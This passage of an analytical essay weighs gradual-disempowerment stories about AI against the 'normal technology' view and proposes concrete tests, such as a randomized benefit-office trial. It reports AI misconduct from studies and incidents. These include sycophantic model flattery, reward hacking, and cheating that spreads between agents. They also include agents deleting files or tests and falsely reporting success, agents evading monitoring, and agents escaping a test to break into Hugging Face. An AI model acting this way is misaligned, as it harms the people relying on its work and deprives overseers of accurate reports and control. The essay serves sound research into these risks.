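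Governments froze their opponents' bank accounts long before AI, so a critic who thinks AI adds nothing new would also ask who ordered a freeze. McCaslin and colleagues defined extinction as a population below 5,000, so their results have little bearing on a world in which people are comfortable but have no influence.

*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which progress speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual. In another attempt, members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop in July 2025. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they were surprised to find none. Both camps thought AI might soon match experts on most existing benchmarks and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. Both also expected that AI would not be discovering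 new science independently by early 2029, though the *AI 2027* camp only barely agreed. Because both camps made that forecast, whether it comes true can't do much to show which camp is right.

The two sides also disagree about which questions divide them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they saw the main points of disagreement quite differently. For example, they don't think it matters much whether AI can improve its own design, because they expect the main limits on its power to come from outside the system.

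"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion bears on slow failure because an AI that was meaningfully better than people at persuasion could help a company or government manipulate citizens, as Christiano fears.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find their thesis "almost tautological" and that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of it. They predict slow effects even if AI's abilities advance quickly, so evidence against their view has to come from how organizations use AI and what happens afterward.

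### Five tests

The table applies the same approach to slow failure. Its predictions are reconstructed from each side's writing, so a particular defender or critic might want to change them before agreeing to a test.

| What to measure | If the slow-failure story is right | If the problem is an ordinary one | If societies adapt | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between headline figures and independently judged outcomes where AI takes over work | Widens, and keeps widening after repairs | Matches the gap in human-run offices with the same incentives | Opens, then closes as people fix the figures | Badly run offices may adopt AI first |
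| How often policy follows public opinion as revenue moves from wages to AI profits | Falls, even in established democracies | Depends on lobbying and wealth, whatever the source of revenue | Holds steady, or recovers after voters react | Aging populations and public debt also limit what governments can do |
| Time from finding an AI harm to correcting it | Grows | Depends on the industry's political power, as with tobacco | Shrinks as regulators gain experience | People fix the easy harms first |
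| Cost of running an organization without its AI for a month | Rises until the organization can't bear it | Is high but stable, as with any large supplier | Falls as organizations keep spare staff and compatible records | Managers who like the AI may exaggerate the cost |
| Whether people may overrule AI decisions, and how many planted errors they do overrule | They keep the power on paper but catch fewer and fewer errors | They catch as many as they would from human colleagues | They catch most, or improve after training | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

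Government responsiveness is the hardest of these to test soon, because no state yet lives mainly on AI profits. The evidence from oil states mostly concerns autocracies, so Ireland, an established democracy, might be a better place to start. It gets more than a quarter of its tax revenue from company profits, much of it from a handful of American technology and drug companies. Researchers could check whether new laws match earlier opinion polls less closely as the share of revenue from profits rises. But most Irish adults still work and pay taxes, so a reassuring result would not tell us much about a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

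Correction times are easy to misreport. Suppose researchers find ten AI harms in 2027, and by 2030 regulators have corrected six of them, each within a year. An agency could truthfully announce that the harms it corrected took under a year to fix, but it should also report that 40% of the harms remained uncorrected after three years. Researchers should also compare harms of similar difficulty, because if regulators deal with the easy ones first, the average correction time will grow even if regulators are getting better at correcting harms.

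People need to agree beforehand on how much expense and disruption from withdrawing AI is bearable. An organization might call withdrawal bearable if a month without AI cost less than 2% of its annual budget and delayed fewer than one payment in twenty. Without an agreed limit, a defender of the stories can call any inconvenience lock-in, and an optimist can say that an organization could always withdraw its AI if it wanted to.

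### Working one test: the extra gap in benefit offices

The gap between headline figures and real outcomes is the best candidate for a full test because it is central to Part I of Christiano's post and a government could start measuring it now.

Suppose a government picks 100 of its 200 benefit offices at random and gives them an AI system at the start of 2028. The other 100 keep their human caseworkers until the end of 2033. Managers in both groups earn the same bonus, based on the share of decisions their office reports as correct. The AI must decide at least 80% of claims in its offices, so that nobody can later say its role was too small.

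Every year an independent panel re-decides 100 randomly chosen claims from each office, without knowing the original decision or which group the office belongs to. If an office reports that 95% of its decisions were correct and the panel agrees with only 90%, its gap is 5 points. The main result is the extra gap, the average gap in the AI offices minus the average gap in the human ones. The panel publishes it every year, and the ministry may change the AI, the bonus or the way offices count correct decisions.

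With 200 offices, the margin of error on the extra gap would be about 1.6 points. This assumes that true gaps vary between offices with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that checking only 100 claims at each office adds an error of about 3 points to its figure. The panel would review 20,000 claims a year, which would take about six people at half an hour per claim.

Before the trial starts, each side writes down how likely it thinks each result is. The numbers here are made up to illustrate the kind of commitment needed.

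| Extra gap in the AI offices | Defender of Part I | Critic who sees an ordinary problem | Optimist about adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 points in 2030, and larger in 2033 | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| At least 5 points in 2030, but under 2 in 2033 | 15% | 10% | 60% |
| Under 2 points in both years | 15% | 70% | 20% |
| Anything else | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A gap that kept growing would count against the optimist's account, because the ministry would have had a public report every year showing what was wrong. It would also count against the critic's, because human-run offices with the same bonus would have done better. By Bayes's rule, this result should multiply the odds of the defender's account against either rival by six.

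If the gap opened and then closed, the defender would have to explain why people corrected the proxy in a setting so close to the one Christiano describes. If the gap never opened, that would be stronger evidence against the story, because the figure would have become no more misleading even though an AI had made most of the decisions for six years and managers had been rewarded for a flattering figure.

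Neither of these good results would refute gradual disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, because their argument doesn't require AI to distort any figures. Voters, courts and newspapers could also still put pressure on the ministry, so a successful repair would be stronger evidence against the mechanism in Part I than against the claim that a whole society could lose the ability to make repairs.

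The government may be the biggest obstacle to finishing the trial. If the AI offices turn out to be much cheaper, ministers will be reluctant to keep 100 offices on the old system until 2033. A trial that ended in 2030 could show whether the gap opened, but it would be too short to show whether people could close it.

### Observations that all sides expect

Many of the events that people cite in this debate would happen on any of the three views:

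- **Wide use of AI.** Both camps in the Asterisk essay expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet, so millions more users would surprise neither.
- **Rising polarization.** American politics was becoming more polarized long before chatbots. A defender can call further polarization a loss of human control over culture, a critic can blame media companies, and an optimist can see the start of a political response.
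- **Protests against AI.** Jedlička expects them, but Christiano also expects populist movements that achieve little. The useful observation is whether companies or governments change how they use AI afterward.
- **A spectacular AI failure.** Christiano expects occasional failures in Part II, and optimists expect accidents to lead to better rules. What regulators do over the next few years tells us more than the accident does.
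- **Strong feelings about AI companions.** Jedlička thinks some people will bond with AI systems and defend them, while others will feel that the systems limit their freedom and resist. He considers both plausible, so neither would be evidence for his view.

The superforecasters' answers give some support for such a list. They were asked whether AI systems would be buying more than $1 million of goods and services a year on their own by 2030, and whether American charitable giving would fall dramatically, or corruption or autocracy rise dramatically, by 2050. Neither outcome would change their average estimate of the probability of extinction. The experts' answers differed. The institutional decline would make them slightly less worried, and the autonomous purchases would make them 1.6 times as worried, though only four experts answered the question about purchases, so that result may be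 noise.

### When failure is always still to come

A defender can respond to any good result by saying that it came too early to count against the story. Sometimes this is reasonable, since wages in Kulveit and colleagues' model collapse only late in automation. But if a defender can always postpone the predicted failure, no observation could count against the story.

Stating the stages in advance limits this. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) complains that people mostly describe catastrophic AI risks vaguely, and maps each one as a path from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model that could help someone make one, the event is a release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Gradual loss of control is one of the six risks Chin covers.

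A slow-failure path needs more steps, and each step needs a deadline. A defender might commit to these:

1. Within three years of AI deciding 80% of a country's benefit claims, caseworkers catch fewer than half of the planted errors.
2. Within three more years, the ministry can no longer pay most claimants on time during a month without AI.
3. Within ten years of the start, a court orders a change to the system and the ministry cannot carry it out.

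The test period begins when AI does a certain share of the work, so slow adoption delays the test but doesn't invalidate it. If AI reaches 80% of the work in a country and caseworkers there still catch 90% of errors three years later, a defender of the story has to become less confident.

Suppose she first gave the story a 20% chance, and thought the first stage had a 70% chance of arriving on time if the story was true and a 30% chance if it was false. If the deadline passes without it, her estimate should fall to about 10%. If the same stage also fails to appear in tax appeals and then in policing, and the cases are independent, her estimate should fall to about 4% and then 2%. She can still say that failure will come later, but she has to admit it has become much less likely.

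This works less well for Part II, where good early behavior is expected whether or not the story is true, so the evidence would have to come from tests of the AI itself.

Optimistic predictions also need deadlines to be testable. Jedlička allows the social forces he describes years or decades to act, so if a harm worsens for twenty years without an effective response, someone who shares his view can still say that the revolt is coming.

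Jedlička also points out that a warning can prevent what it predicts. If governments restricted AI because of the slow-failure stories and nothing terrible happened, defenders would say the warning had worked and critics would say there had never been any danger. To avoid this, both sides could agree beforehand on which measures would cancel a forecast, such as a law requiring a person to approve every benefit decision. The forecast would then apply only to countries without such a law. If countries respond to AI as differently as he expects, there should be some with the law and some without it to compare.

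## What has happened since 2019

The critic on the Alignment Forum who brought up Dantzig's diet also saw no particular evidence, as the 2010s ended, that Part I of Christiano's post was coming true, although companies were already using a lot of machine learning. The critic argued that a gradual failure should begin to show well before AI matches human abilities, and asked how capable AI would have to become before anyone noticed one if it hadn't begun yet.

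A commenter replied, reasonably, that AI still had very little effect on the economy. The commenter also argued that disputes about biased algorithms were an early sign of Part I, because nobody can measure fairness. This argument was weaker, because researchers had plenty of measures of fairness, but the measures conflicted. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved that an imperfect risk score cannot meet three reasonable standards of fairness at once if the groups it covers differ in how often the predicted event happens. Human judges face the same conflict. Part I instead requires an AI that improves a measure until the measure no longer tracks what people want, so in 2019 the critic had the stronger case.

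Much more evidence is available now than in 2019. Some of it concerns what AI systems do when people reward them for a score, and some concerns whether people can still direct the companies and governments that use these systems. Evidence of the first kind can strongly support the claim that models cheat but only very weakly support the claim that a society is losing control.

### The update that flattered people

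In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals and had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

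The decision to release the update is even closer to Christiano's story than the training was. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have quantified their concern. It released the update based on the test results and the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

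OpenAI recovered quickly. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It then promised to block future releases based on testers' judgment, even when the user tests look good.

This is good evidence for the mechanism in Part I, because it happened in a widely used product whose makers already knew about the risk. But it does little to distinguish the slow-failure story from rival views. A critic of capitalism can say that a company pleased its customers at their expense, as companies did before AI, and an optimist can point to the rollback as evidence that people adapt.

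The rollback is only weak evidence that people will keep correcting such mistakes. OpenAI still had the old version and could easily restore it. The flattery was also obvious. Subtler flattery might have passed the same tests and then gone unnoticed, since Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated those conversations highly.

### How often agents cheat

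Reward hacking is now common enough to interfere with testing. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often different models cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives results for 20 models, averaged over 25 scenarios. One scenario asks an agent to free up space in a shared file store. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that did so by deleting a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

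| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, which belongs to one of the most capable models in the world. That model would presumably be good at finding loopholes if it searched for them. So more capable models don't always cheat more, and developers seem able to reduce cheating a lot. This is moderate evidence that people adapt.

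It would be stronger if the tracker had results from more than one version of the test. With only one, nobody can yet say whether cheating is becoming rarer overall. A published cheating rate is also a proxy for cheating in real work, and developers now have a reason to lower it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so developers can't train on them, but a model might still learn to behave well whenever it seems to be taking a test. If rates in the tracker fell over the next few years while cheating in real work stayed the same, that would be the kind of gap Part I predicts.

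Someone would have to measure the real work, and Zhang (2026) has made a start. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a software test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests, much like a police officer who improves the crime figures by leaving out a crime.

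### Cheating that spreads

Slow-failure stories are more plausible if bad habits spread between agents, because one dishonest agent among honest ones does little lasting damage. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent wrote code that had to pass a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to game the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not do the task.

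The results in the table come from one OpenAI model, which Vaid used in most of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw the cheats still cheated. Rejecting a cheat is evidently not enough to stop other agents from cheating if they can still read it.

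Some agents cheated without an example to copy. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 cheated in teams that were not told this and had no earlier work to look at. This is the study's most direct support for Part I, because telling agents which measure counted seems to have led many of them to pursue it against their instructions.

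Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

Other results are more encouraging. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. The habit of cheating also often faded. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem, against 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% against 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that tried a second problem cheated on it.

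Warnings from honest agents helped, but they had to come early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one the record had already marked as accepted. This resembles Collingridge's argument that a technology is harder to control once it is entrenched.

Vaid's experiments are moderate evidence that AI systems can pass bad habits to one another and that checking each system alone will miss this. They are weaker evidence for Part II, in which one system's failure pushes others into unfamiliar conditions, because Vaid's agents mostly copied what they saw. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results can't show how often cheating like this would start in a real company.

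### Does a sudden break-in fit a slow story?

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes the incident as a prominent case of reward hacking.

The break-in doesn't fit gradual disempowerment very well. No institution had slowly come to depend on these agents, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be just as strong if the break-in had never happened. The event better fits what people who expect a sudden AI takeover describe, since many agents acted together against a target that nobody had authorized.

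Part II does allow for occasional dramatic failures that people contain, and the break-in also resembles Part I in being a case of reward hacking. But optimists expect accidents too, and a story that fits both smooth decline and sudden break-ins risks fitting any outcome. The break-in is therefore good evidence that proxy-seeking can cause serious harm, but very weak evidence that the harm will build up slowly. It would be stronger evidence if OpenAI and other developers kept having similar incidents after trying to prevent them.

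### From cheating models to a weaker society

Most harm from misbehaving agents so far has little to do with who runs society. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. About 79% describe either no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4% describe severe harm. These shares are rough because a language model sorted the reports and nobody has verified them. They also leave out harm that nobody noticed, which is the main concern in slow-failure stories.

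Kulveit and colleagues make a claim about human influence over the economy, culture and the state, so testing whether a model cheats cannot confirm or refute it. Their argument applies even if AI is obedient. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* correctly describes their paper as a scenario, not as evidence that people have lost control. To judge the scenario, we have to look at how much work people have handed over to AI and what they can still change.

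### Work handed to AI

Anthropic publishes some of the most striking figures, and they concern its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that by August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from general instructions under human supervision. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

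These figures come from ratings that Claude made using about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial reason to like a high number, although a high number also makes regulation more likely. It plans to let outside evaluators check the measurements.

The figures on oversight bear more directly on Christiano's story. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and found that an automated monitor had blocked about one in 47,000 of them. A second monitor examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Christiano predicted in 2019 that people would automate the job of correcting AI because it would become too much for them, and this has happened at Anthropic. The match is impressive but only moderately strong evidence, since anyone who expected companies to run agents on this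 scale would also have expected automated checks. More worryingly, he also predicted that the automated correctors would pursue measurable goals of their own, and the figures can't show whether they do. Planting errors among the transcripts and counting how many reach a person would be a better test.

Little of this has reached the wider economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs that AI has raised productivity "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom that came with it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity seem small so far. The fall in hiring of young Americans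 may be an exception, but economists disagree about its cause.

Slow adoption supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected organizations to lag far behind the technology, but it isn't much evidence against slow failure. One reading applies the story only once AI runs more than 90% of the economy, and on that reading the test has hardly begun. Even at Anthropic, Claude led only about a quarter of the research, with people supervising. The next question is whether those people could go back to doing that work themselves.

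Furman also gives an example from government. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he defends his remark that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI systems over 20 of the staff at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. He thinks about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's 35 people did when he ran it. Many of his friends and former colleagues objected, and Irwin (2026) reported on their concerns in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*.

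This was a thought experiment, so it is weak evidence about what governments have actually handed over to AI. But it shows how a loss of influence could begin with a sensible decision. Junior advisers cost money and may be slower than AI, yet some of them become the senior officials who know enough to reject its advice. If a government stopped hiring junior advisers in 2027, it might not notice the shortage of such officials until the 2040s.

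Companies still seem to be giving people new duties as AI takes over old ones. According to EconoTimes, an April 2026 MIT report on more than 20 companies found that workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The report found no consistent change in the skills they needed. That slightly favors the optimists, provided workers are actually supervising the systems. Margaret Mitchell and two co-authors argued in August that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long use of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it.

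### Promises and delays

Optimists can point to people in the industry who want to slow AI down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI, according to IT之家's summary.

Clarke's first route to lock-in is competition. A coordinated slowdown would address it, because no company would have to fall behind by stopping alone. But an executive could call for one whether or not rivals would ever agree, so the call is very weak evidence for either side. If companies kept to such an agreement even when they lost business by doing so, that would count against Clarke.

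Anthropic says that the outside evaluators who are to check its measurements will also verify its safety practices and report incidents. It says they will come from several organizations and have about as much access as its own risk teams.

The plan is voluntary, and it is better evidence that executives have noticed a problem than that anyone has fixed it. A defender of the slow-failure story would also expect promises like this, and would predict that the evaluators end up checking whatever is easiest to document. The evaluators' reports should help show which side is right, especially if they contain findings that Anthropic would have preferred to keep private and has to act on.

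The European Union has delayed the special duties that its AI Act places on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028.

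This is modest evidence for the slow-failure side, because the duties cover the kind of quiet, official decision in which a bad proxy could do lasting harm, and lawmakers postponed them before they could work. The delay may also have an ordinary explanation, since the technical standards that companies needed were late. But the same amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of people, and that ban took effect in December 2026, so Europe acted faster on a harm that anyone can recognize than on harms that an inspector would have to look for.

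A delay of a year or so is short compared with the decades governments took to regulate tobacco and lead. A second postponement would be more worrying, especially if officials defended it by saying their agencies could no longer manage without the systems the law was meant to control.
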